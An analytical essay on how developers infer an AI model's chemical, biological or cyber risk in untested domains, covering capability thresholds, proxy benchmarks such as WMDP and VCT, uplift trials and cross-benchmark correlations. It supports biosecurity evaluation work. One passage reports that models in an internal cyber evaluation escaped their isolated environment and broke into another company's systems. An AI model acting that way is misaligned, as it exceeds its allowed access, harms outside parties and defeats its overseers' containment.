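# Inferring an AI model's risk in one hazardous domain from its capability in another

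## Hazardous domains, thresholds and how models are tested

Before releasing a large AI model, developers test whether it could help someone cause mass harm, for example by making a chemical or biological weapon or by attacking computer networks. A hazardous domain is a field in which expert help could enable harm on that scale. Each domain holds many more substances, organisms and techniques than there are tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *BioTIER* (2026) points out that the existing benchmarks are often small or narrow even in biology, which developers test more than any other CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) field. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers' own tests follow a small number of specific routes to harm, so a model that does badly on all of them may still be useful on a route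 that nobody tested.

Any decision about safeguards therefore depends partly on capabilities that developers have not measured. Developers estimate these by cross-domain inference, concluding from a model's capability with one hazard that it probably has similar capability with a related one. For example, a model that can plan and troubleshoot one difficult chemical synthesis will probably be of some help with a related synthesis. Developers measure the model in the tested domain and infer its capability in the untested domain. The two domains may be as different as biology and chemistry, or as similar as two syntheses within chemistry.

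### Uplift and capability thresholds

A model adds little danger if it only repeats information found in any library, so developers try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares uplift to adding rungs to a ladder. A novice and a state laboratory both start with some rungs, such as money, training or equipment, and a model can add others. The danger a model adds depends on which rungs a group is missing, so the same model can give a large uplift to one group and almost none to another.

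*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models help novices solve biology problems. The novices worked on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models, and the others had only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure, a 4.16-fold improvement, is a ratio of odds, so it is higher than 17 divided by 5.

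A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the threshold covered all CBRN weapons together. A model would reach it if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic measured success against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because, if it were updated as new tools came out, every new model would look like a small addition to the last.

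By July 2026 the company was working with two joint thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines as follows:

- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to deploy them.
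- **CB-2** concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can stand in for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, though it concedes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. A model can meet either definition through chemistry or through biology, so strong results in one field can place it in a category that names both. Google DeepMind has a "Critical Capability Level" for CBRN and an alert threshold below it. According to *BioTIER*, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro reached only the alert threshold.

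Most of what outsiders know about these judgements comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic issues one with each release and also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models. It withholds some CBRN thresholds and results that it considers too sensitive to publish.

### Rule-out and rule-in tests

If a model misses a performance target on a rule-out test, Anthropic concludes that the model is below the threshold and does not yet have the capability of concern. Rule-in tests, which are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, are much harder to run because they require a higher level of performance, achieved consistently and reliably, and usually involve trials with human participants. Most of the tests in the 2025 card are rule-out tests.

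A rule-out test uses a task that any dangerous model would have to be able to do. Failure is therefore evidence that a model is not dangerous, but success does not show that it is, because the model may lack some other ability that the real work requires.

A single task can be used both to rule a threshold out and to rule it in if it has two cut-offs. For a pair of long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the threshold out and a score above 80% as ruling it in, with more testing needed in between. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, so the results were inconclusive. After considering all its evidence, the company said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. Because it could not rule this out, it released the model with the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

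### The main kinds of test

Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest tests to run. A computer can mark them, and developers can put the same questions to every model. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) counted automatically graded question sets as about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They also found that only this kind of test allows easy comparison between companies and over time. However, it doesn't show whether a model that recognises right answers can put them together into a working plan.

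Long agentic tasks get closer to that. The model works through a problem with many steps, using search and specialist software, and evaluators grade what it produces. The result depends heavily on how hard the evaluators try to bring out the model's best work. Anthropic studies failed attempts and rewrites its prompts. Where it can, it also tests a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

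In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and probe the model in long conversations. Biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days doing this with the 2025 Claude models. Anthropic asked for a written judgement on whether release without stronger safeguards would meaningfully raise the risk, and set no pass mark. The specialists reported that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk at certain stages of the work, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many actors from succeeding. Experts can tell trivial mistakes from critical ones, which automatic marking often cannot, but their judgements are hard to compare across models or teams.

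Uplift trials measure how well people perform with a model's help. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for a hazardous biological project, and Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%, those with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, which are uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4 scored below 2.8, but the company judged the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That seems right for such a small trial, in which the averages had margins of 11 to 13 points. The 5-times level is harder to make sense of because, as Ho and Berg noted, five times a baseline of 25% would be 125%.

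*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to go beyond written plans and test laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with or without language models on five practical tasks over eight weeks. The tasks were a safe stand-in for hazardous work. Participants received no protocols, and no coaching beyond safety training and a session on using the models. Despite the models' strong benchmark scores, the completion rate was no higher with them (5.2%) than without them (6.6%).

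Trials on that scale are too slow and costly to repeat for every release. Anthropic ran no chemical or biological red-teaming and no uplift trials for Claude Opus 5, reasoning that the model did not advance beyond one it had already assessed. It relied instead on automated tests and comparison with the earlier model. For many models, most of the new evidence therefore comes from the cheaper kinds of test.

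### WMDP and VCT

Two benchmarks recur throughout this field. One developer's description of its own methods, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), names both.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The score is the percentage of right answers, and each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. Li and colleagues describe a set of 4,157 questions, but the biology and chemistry parts in common use are somewhat smaller than the ones they describe, with 1,273 and 408 questions. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions avoid the most dangerous knowledge, and each covers what the paper calls a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of it.

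According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps. WMDP is in effect a test for ruling out risk, and it can now rarely do that. Ho and Berg already called it largely saturated in June 2025, meaning that scores were too close to the top to reveal much more about risk. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four openly available models, which range from 78% to 86% on biology and from 65% to 77% on chemistry. Even the lowest of these scores is far above chance.

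The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built it from questions by expert virologists about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. Many include an image. The questions draw on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and seldom write down, and the virologists tried to make the answers impossible to find online. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore measures skills relevant to risk, but not the ability to cause harm from start to finish.

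In the usual format of VCT, each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and a model earns the mark only if it judges all of them correctly. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000. Expert virologists, with internet access and questions from their own specialities, averaged 22.1%. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with language models. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% in Anthropic's tests of July 2026.

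*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an earlier gap of this kind (43.8% for a model against 22.1% for experts) as informative but cautions that benchmarks have limits. One limit is all-or-nothing marking, under which an expert who misjudges a single statement in ten scores the same as one who knows nothing. The results in the *Beam Model Technical Report* also aren't directly comparable with scores on the full test, because they come from a text-only version that omits the 172 of 279 questions that require images.

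Whether VCT is also saturated depends on its use. It has little value left for ruling models out, but it can still show that one model is stronger than another. Anthropic said in May 2025 that VCT was saturated, because an older Claude model had already beaten the experts' average and the test can no longer rule out a model that scores above that average. A month later, Ho and Berg named VCT as the exception among the common benchmarks, because models were still far from a perfect score.

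### Why developers rely on proxy tests

WMDP and VCT are both proxy tests, which use safer tasks or questions in place of dangerous ones. Developers cannot test the dangerous capability directly, because nobody can lawfully ask a model to guide the making of a weapon and then check whether the weapon works. Writing the questions can also be hazardous, because a public list of the most sensitive facts would help the people it was meant to guard against.

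Evaluators can test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks by letting it attack a practice network, but even this can be unsafe. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In light of such failures, CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real conditions and should not try to.

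Researchers can partly measure how well a proxy represents what it stands in for. While assembling WMDP, Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and later used them as a private test. Two openly available models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers applied a technique for removing hazardous knowledge, which lowered both scores. This is good evidence that milder questions can stand in for more dangerous ones, but it covers only two fairly small models and only multiple-choice questions in biology.

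The evidence is thinner for the later steps, from written answers to what a person could do in practice. Anthropic calls text-based uplift trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, which also involve access to materials and an actor's persistence. It says that its best estimates of real-world uplift rest on a probabilistic model. Some inference is therefore unavoidable even within a single domain. A developer who tests virology is already reasoning from safe questions to hazardous work, and from written answers to laboratory skill. Extending the conclusion to chemistry adds another inference, which carries over any errors in the earlier ones.

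## The argument from one hazard to its neighbours

Cross-domain inference depends on a skill, such as planning or troubleshooting, that is needed for work on both hazards. The inference may extend to another organism or substance in the same family, to a different domain, or to any domain where general scientific ability is useful. The further it extends, the less the tested and untested work have in common.

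### How far the inference travels

People often make the inference within a family of hazards without noticing it. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025) treats scores on the VCT benchmark, which 57 expert virologists helped to develop, as a "reasonable proxy of genuinely useful virological ability". On that view, a model that can troubleshoot the procedures in the questions can also troubleshoot similar work with viruses that the questions don't mention.

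In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls skill at designing biological sequences, such as RNA and proteins, "a common upstream input to many threat pathways". Its examples range from pathogens to toxins, and it reasons that better design raises the risk from all of them at once. This can be true even of hazards that don't resemble one another, as long as each depends on the same early step. Anthropic treats its design test only as an early indicator of this skill, "necessary but insufficient", so a good score does not by itself prove that a model can design novel sequences.

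Inferring chemical risk from biological capability is a longer step. All five of Anthropic's automated tests of Opus 5 for chemical and biological risk were biological, and the company did no red-teaming on chemical weapons. It still places the model in the joint CB-1 category because the model is broadly more capable than earlier models it already treated as CB-1. Biology alone could justify this, but the company also monitors for chemical risks and blocks some chemical weapons content, so in practice it allows for the possibility that the model could help with chemical weapons too.

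The largest inference is from general scientific ability to ability in a hazardous domain. AI Frontiers reasons that virology is part of science, so if models are reaching PhD level in other sciences, we should expect the same in virology. The article uses this to explain a result that researchers had already measured, but the same reasoning would apply to a field with no test. Anthropic reasons similarly in its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, which it considers stronger than Opus 5 in biology. Mythos 5 generally outperformed earlier models for which the company had not ruled out CB-1. Anthropic says it would therefore assign Mythos 5 to CB-1 by default, unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary.

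Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and attributes the model's skill at them to general improvement. On ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside a web browser, Opus 5 produced 99 complete attacks and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, produced 2. If Anthropic is right, the model made a large gain in a hazardous domain without anyone aiming for it. However, Opus 5 also became much better at programming, which has a lot in common with attacking software, so the gain may have come from programming and not from scientific ability in general.

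Some arguments resemble cross-domain inference but have a different basis. In 2025, AI Frontiers urged companies to start work on cyber safeguards because of what had happened in biology. It expected models to become expert at cyberattack because developers were working on those skills, not because of the models' virology scores. The lesson it drew from biology was that safeguards take months to build, so companies should not wait for proof of danger.

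A model's general ability gives developers a reason to worry about many domains, but they can infer little from it about which tasks the model can do in a given domain. It is also a good guide only to the extent that scores in different domains rise together, which is a statistical question.

### What has to be true

Whatever the distance, the argument has the same four premises:

- The tested and untested hazards require some of the same skills.
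- The test measured those skills, and not the model's memory of a particular case.
- A lack of those skills is what stops attackers from succeeding.
- Nothing specific to the untested hazard prevents the model from helping with it.

If two hazards share skills, a model that does well on one should not consistently do badly on the other. Anthropic had experts test Mythos 5 in both chemistry and biology. Both groups found the model strong at operational planning and at choosing between candidates when several properties mattered. Both complained of over-optimistic plans, inconsistent estimates, few original ideas and a tendency to lose track of constraints in long sessions. The chemists rated its help somewhat higher than the median biology rating. We would expect these results if the model used the same skills in both fields. But the chemists found that it could not reliably write or check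 the standard notation for molecules, a weakness that a biology test would probably miss.

The results for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in September 2026, are harder to interpret. The company asked experts to rate the model's uplift from 0 to 4. The median among biologists was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Three chemists are too few to show whether the disagreement reflects the model, the problems they chose or their standards.

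The premise about memory would be false if scores fell sharply on problems the model could not have seen. Anthropic's sequence-design test uses unpublished data to guard against this. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from a laboratory measurement, but is not told what was measured. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Opus 5's average result was better than the results of three-quarters of the 57 people who had taken the test. Remembering published work would have helped little, so this is good evidence of a real skill.

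A skill learned on one case may still fail to carry over to a closely related one. In a companion test, models had to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble correctly. For some attempts, Anthropic gave them published data on a different variety of the same virus. Several earlier Claude models did worse with these data than without them, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic attributes the difference to Mythos 5's better scientific judgement. The data were sound, but they probably misled the weaker models because they described a different variety of the virus.

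The premise about what stops attackers can fail in two ways. First, people who have the skill may still be unable to complete another step. Anthropic's testers used Mythos 5 to produce chemical plans that were plausible on paper, but the plans depended on untested physics, and the model could not solve the problems of scaling up. If scaling up is the bottleneck, better planning adds little. Second, attackers may already have the skill. A reader of the 2024 essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* asked what would follow if people succeeded at a high rate both with and without AI. Another answered that this would be bad news, but that safeguards on models would probably not reduce the risk.

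People also disagree about which skills are scarce. The essay argues that basic laboratory technique takes months to learn from experienced scientists, which makes it a barrier for terrorists. One reader called this "a very thin line of defense", because many people have had some laboratory training. Both could be right, since the two claims concern different attackers. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices were no more likely to complete practical tasks with language models than without them, but that result does not apply to people who have the manual skills and lack only advice.

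Obstacles specific to the untested hazard are the hardest thing to check for. A material may be difficult to obtain, or the developer may have filtered the relevant facts out of the training data. A biology test cannot reveal an obstacle that exists only in chemistry. To find one, the developer needs someone who knows the untested domain, even if that person never runs a full test.

### From related knowledge to real risk

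Developers also need to decide how strong a conclusion to draw. They might conclude that the model knows facts about the neighbouring hazard, that it can do related tasks, that it gives people uplift, or that it raises the risk of harm. Each conclusion requires more evidence than the one before.

A developer can conclude that a model knows facts about a neighbouring hazard by assuming only that its training material covered that hazard about as well as the tested one. That assumption is often reasonable for published science, and models have long done well on tests of such knowledge. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on the WMDP benchmark, where human experts scored 60%.

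To do a task, the model must also combine those facts and adapt when something goes wrong. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* compares laboratory work to cooking, in which a recipe seldom works perfectly the first time in an unfamiliar kitchen. It describes two results from around 2024. In a UK AI Safety Institute test, models answered difficult biology questions as well as PhD students who had an hour per question and could look things up online. In a test by the research organisation FutureHouse, models were well below PhD-level researchers at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The researchers could use tools that the models did not have, so the true gap may have been smaller.

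That gap has since narrowed. OpenAI's o3 had scored 78% on ProtocolQA, a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, by April 2025, compared with an expert average of 79%, according to AI Frontiers. Three months later, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) still found a difference across 18 models. It placed their ability to troubleshoot biological procedures in its "green" zone, where ordinary monitoring is enough, and their hazardous biological knowledge in its "yellow" zone, which calls for stronger safeguards.

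Shanghai AI Lab also tested the models' hazardous knowledge in chemistry, but not their ability to troubleshoot chemical work. Anyone wanting to judge that ability would have had to infer it from the models' knowledge of chemistry and their practical skill in biology. The lab was cautious about making that inference. It wrote that it could not rule out most models being in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risk, and that any further claim would need detailed study of how an attack might happen.

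Uplift depends on the user as well as the model. The user must be able to ask for the right help and act on it, and must not already have equally good help from another source. CSIS therefore argues that evaluators should ask how a model's performance changes a credible route to harm, as well as whether the model can do a task. A capable model may give little uplift to someone who does not know what to ask. Anthropic's science fellows needed their own expertise to phrase questions that drew out useful answers when they tested Mythos 5.1. The company also observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward.

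The most direct evidence that a model can help people in a neighbouring field comes from a crop-protection exercise. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with a language-model expert and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Using Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

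These results suggest that the model made up for much of the specialist knowledge the generalists lacked. But they come from only eleven teams, and the exercise compared specialists with generalists, not people with and without the model. The generalists had PhDs in biology, so the exercise is better evidence about scientists who move into a neighbouring field than about novices.

Uplift becomes a real risk only if someone wants to cause harm, gets past the safeguards, obtains materials and succeeds in the physical work. AI Frontiers bases its estimate on how many people have the relevant skills, whether they intend harm and how severe the harm would be. It counts a few hundred virologists from top programmes, and argues that if language models gave hundreds of millions of people the same skills, a deliberate release would become more likely "by orders of magnitude". This assumes that access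 to a chatbot is equivalent to years of training, which the trial by Hong and colleagues gives reason to doubt. But the argument can hold under a much weaker assumption, because if only one user in ten thousand gained a usable skill, that would still be tens of thousands of people.

There is some evidence that people try to misuse AI models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers attempts that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and biological misuse. A disrupted attempt is evidence of intent, but it does not show whether the person would have succeeded or how much the model would have helped. Crossing a capability threshold does not establish real risk either, because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines such thresholds by capabilities that may pose unacceptable risks if there are no effective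 safeguards.

### Why success tells more than failure

Success in the tested domain is stronger evidence about a neighbouring hazard than failure is. To succeed, a model needs the skill that both domains require and whatever else is specific to the tested one, so success on a sound test shows that it has the shared skill. A model that fails may have the shared skill and lack only what is specific to the tested domain, which the neighbouring hazard may not require.

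A pass can be much stronger evidence about the shared skill than a failure. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the shared skill and, if it does, a 50% chance that it can also handle the rest of the test. If the model passes, it must have the shared skill. If it fails, the probability that it has the skill falls only to 33%. In general, if *s* is the initial probability of the shared skill and *a* is the probability that a model with that skill passes, the probability after a failure is *s*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *sa*). If *a* were 90% instead, a failure would lower the probability from 50% to about 9%. Failure is therefore informative when the test requires little besides the shared skill.

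This is consistent with the logic of rule-out tests, in which failure is reassuring and success proves little, because the two methods address different questions. Evaluators use a rule-out test to find out whether a model can do everything that a hazard requires, so failure at any necessary part is enough to show that it can't. In cross-domain inference, they look for a skill that other hazards also require, and one success is enough to show that the model has it. Failure on a rule-out test is reassuring about a neighbouring hazard only if that hazard requires the same task.

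Models can also score poorly for reasons unrelated to skill. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their safeguards refuse risky biology tasks. Evaluators may also give a model too few resources to show what it can do. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, estimates that the people who took the RNA design test had 2 to 10 times the resources of the model. The style of an answer can also affect its score. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one long virology task, below its predecessor's 0.81, largely because it wrote shorter answers and left out small steps that earned marks. Anthropic did not regard this as a loss of ability.

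Other failures do carry over to neighbouring hazards, because they come from a general weakness. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and an early version of Opus 5 to run a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt, unranked, after abandoning part of the goal, and none in the other. It repeatedly got stuck checking its own work. There were only three runs, but a model that does this would probably struggle with a long chemistry project too. A developer needs to know why a model failed before drawing any conclusion about another hazard.

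A high score can also mislead if the test is a poor proxy for the skill it is meant to measure. Anthropic plans to drop one of its automated tests of DNA design because it increasingly doubts that a good result means the designs would work in biology. A high score on such a test would not establish skill in the tested domain, so it could not support an inference about another domain.

### One missing step

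A threshold that covers a whole process, such as CB-2, which covers the development and deployment of a novel weapon, creates a different imbalance. A critic of such thresholds argued in 2026 that the burden of proof is uneven, because a developer needs evidence about nearly the whole process to declare the threshold crossed but only one missing or uncertain step to deny it. Since nobody can ethically test the whole process, some step will always be uncertain, and decisions will lean towards "not crossed" even if everyone acts in good faith.

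Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 fits this description. The company accepted that the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It still concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, mainly because the model was weak at generating original ideas and at strategic judgement. Anthropic cited similar weaknesses for Mythos 5.1.

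The reply is that developers intend these thresholds to be demanding, because strong safeguards are expensive and restrict people with legitimate uses. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues that tests must be realistic enough to justify such safeguards. The standard it proposes is a trial in which novices attempt a relatively harmless version of the whole process. If any partial skill were enough, nearly every new model would cross the threshold, and it would no longer help developers tell models apart. A model's inability to help with an essential step can also be a good reason to deny that it crosses the threshold, because an attacker who cannot complete that step has no weapon. The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that the model probably does not reach CB-2, but objected that the decision may have depended on fewer than ten experts,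 with no independent check.

The wording of the threshold affects how much one missing step matters. The novel-weapons threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Large but incomplete help could be enough to meet the old threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version leaves out ways a model could contribute other than by substituting for experts.

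The reply seems right about what should count as crossing the threshold, but it leaves open what developers should do before then. The critic proposes intermediate warning levels tied to measurable signs, such as how long a task takes with the model's help or how much correction people have to provide. Anthropic already acts on partial evidence, though at its own discretion rather than because a threshold requires it. It restricts access to advanced biology capabilities in both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it concluded that neither had reached CB-2.

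A model can qualify for CB-2 through either chemistry or biology, so a developer needs a reason in both domains to rule it out. Anthropic's clearest evidence that Opus 5 fell short was the failed protein-design project, which concerned biology. For chemistry, the company had to rely on its judgement that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5, which chemists had tested. That judgement is plausible, because excessive self-checking would hamper work in either field, but it extends a failure in biology to chemistry, where nobody had red-teamed Opus 5.

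## Do scores in different domains rise together?

The correlation between scores in two domains measures how consistently models that do well in one also do well in the other. At a correlation of 0, a model's score in one domain doesn't help predict its score in the other, and at a correlation of 1, it allows a perfect prediction.

### The one-factor model

The simplest explanation for a correlation is that every model has some level of general ability, which helps it in every domain. Its score in domain *d* is then:

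score in *d* = (loading of *d* × general ability) + a part specific to *d*

The loading measures how strongly scores in that domain depend on general ability. The specific part covers everything else that affects the score, such as the amount of training text on the subject and how well the test's format suits the model.

Because tests use different scales, researchers usually standardise the scores. The average model gets 0, and a model one standard deviation above average gets +1, which puts it ahead of about 84% of the group. If two domains share only general ability, their correlation, *r*, is the product of their loadings. The correlation is 0.81 if both loadings are 0.9, and 0.49 if both are 0.7.

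A model that scores *x* in domain A has an expected score of *r* × *x* in domain B. Actual scores in B vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). The expected score in B is closer to the average than the score in A, because a high score in A usually comes partly from factors specific to A, which don't carry over to B.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous in domain B at a score of +1, and that scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. With no test results at all, the chance that a model is over the threshold is about 0.16. A score in A changes that chance as follows:

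| Score in A | Chance of being over the threshold in B if *r* = 0.8 | Chance if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| +1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| +1.5 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| +2 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

If a model scores +1.5 in domain A and the correlation *r* between the two domains is 0.8, its expected score in domain B is 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so it is more likely than not to be over the threshold. If *r* is 0.5, its expected score in B is 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.87, so it is probably under the threshold.

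When the correlation is weaker, a high score in A is less alarming, but an average score is also less reassuring. A model with an average score in A has a 5% chance of being dangerous in B if *r* is 0.8 and a 12% chance if *r* is 0.5. With the weaker correlation, the model would have to score about 0.85 standard deviations below average in A for the risk to fall to 5%. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a risk in B just because the two domains are loosely related.

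The example assumes values for *r* and for the danger threshold on B's scale, but a developer seldom knows either. Nobody can calculate *r* without scores in both domains for a fair number of models. For an untested domain, developers have to use values from domains that somebody has measured.

### Correlations between general benchmarks

Most of the evidence on *r* comes from tests of general skills such as mathematics, programming and science. Researchers often summarise these scores with principal-component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If one such sum accounts for most of the variation, models that rank high on one test tend to rank high on the others.

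*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applies principal component analysis to test scores from 77 openly available models in 21 families. The tests covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the top three for about 97%. The researchers also used results from weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance on agentic tasks accurately, which gives some support to inferring performance on a harder kind of task from simple tests. However, the prediction depended mainly on programming ability, which suggests that a specific skill can matter more than a general one.

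Researchers do not always find a single factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The number of factors depends partly on the statistical rule for deciding which to keep, so it is a poor guide to how many abilities models have.

Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index on the assumption that one number per model is enough to predict its scores across benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The predicted score is σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from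 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But the errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's models did the opposite. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number cannot fully describe a model, but they used one because it was the simplest approach to try.

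A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found a weaker common factor. It used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and the first component accounted for about half of the variation. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, was high for models that were good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models. The analysis filled gaps in the data with similar models' scores, which probably made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

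Epoch AI has also used rank correlations to measure how similarly pairs of benchmarks order the models. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch's summary gives 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, but its notes on method reverse these two figures. Some pairs had as few as five models in common. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.73 among five models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.98, so the median is much more trustworthy than the correlation for any single pair.

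Two 2026 studies use data from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same tests, so we shouldn't count them as independent evidence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* covered 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Under the one-factor model, any two of the benchmarks would therefore have a correlation of about 0.58 or higher.

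*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different settings. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores.

Zhu also tried to predict scores on benchmarks that imitate paid professional work. The average of a model's eleven other scores explained about 77% of the variation in the benchmark left out. The typical error was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.6 in the invented example, where the developer had only one test. At that accuracy, a model whose average was +1.5 would have about a 0.75 chance of being over the threshold in B, compared with 0.63 for a single test and a correlation of 0.8.

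Several broad tests are therefore a better basis for inference than one narrow test. But the eleven other scores usually included three more benchmarks of professional work, so the prediction would probably be less accurate for a domain unlike any that developers had tested. None of the twelve benchmarks was designed to measure help with hazardous work.

### Why pooling old and new models raises the correlation

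Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. If a study includes models from several years, the oldest will score near the bottom and the newest near the top on almost any two tests, even if the tests rank every pair of models released at the same time in opposite orders. Epoch AI warns that its own data has this problem. One of its measures covers models from 2019 to 2025, while another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024. The wider range tends to produce higher correlations.

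Researchers can partly correct for this by removing the part of each score that release date predicts. When Zhu did so, the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is very uncertain, as the 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to +32.7 percentage points, which includes zero. With one entry per model, the fall was larger, at 24.1 points.

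Ryan Kearns found something similar when he adjusted for model size. According to Zhu, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In his thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Kearns also argues that principal components are the wrong tool for deciding what benchmarks measure. They summarise any set of scores, whatever its structure, whereas a factor model can be tested against the data and rejected.

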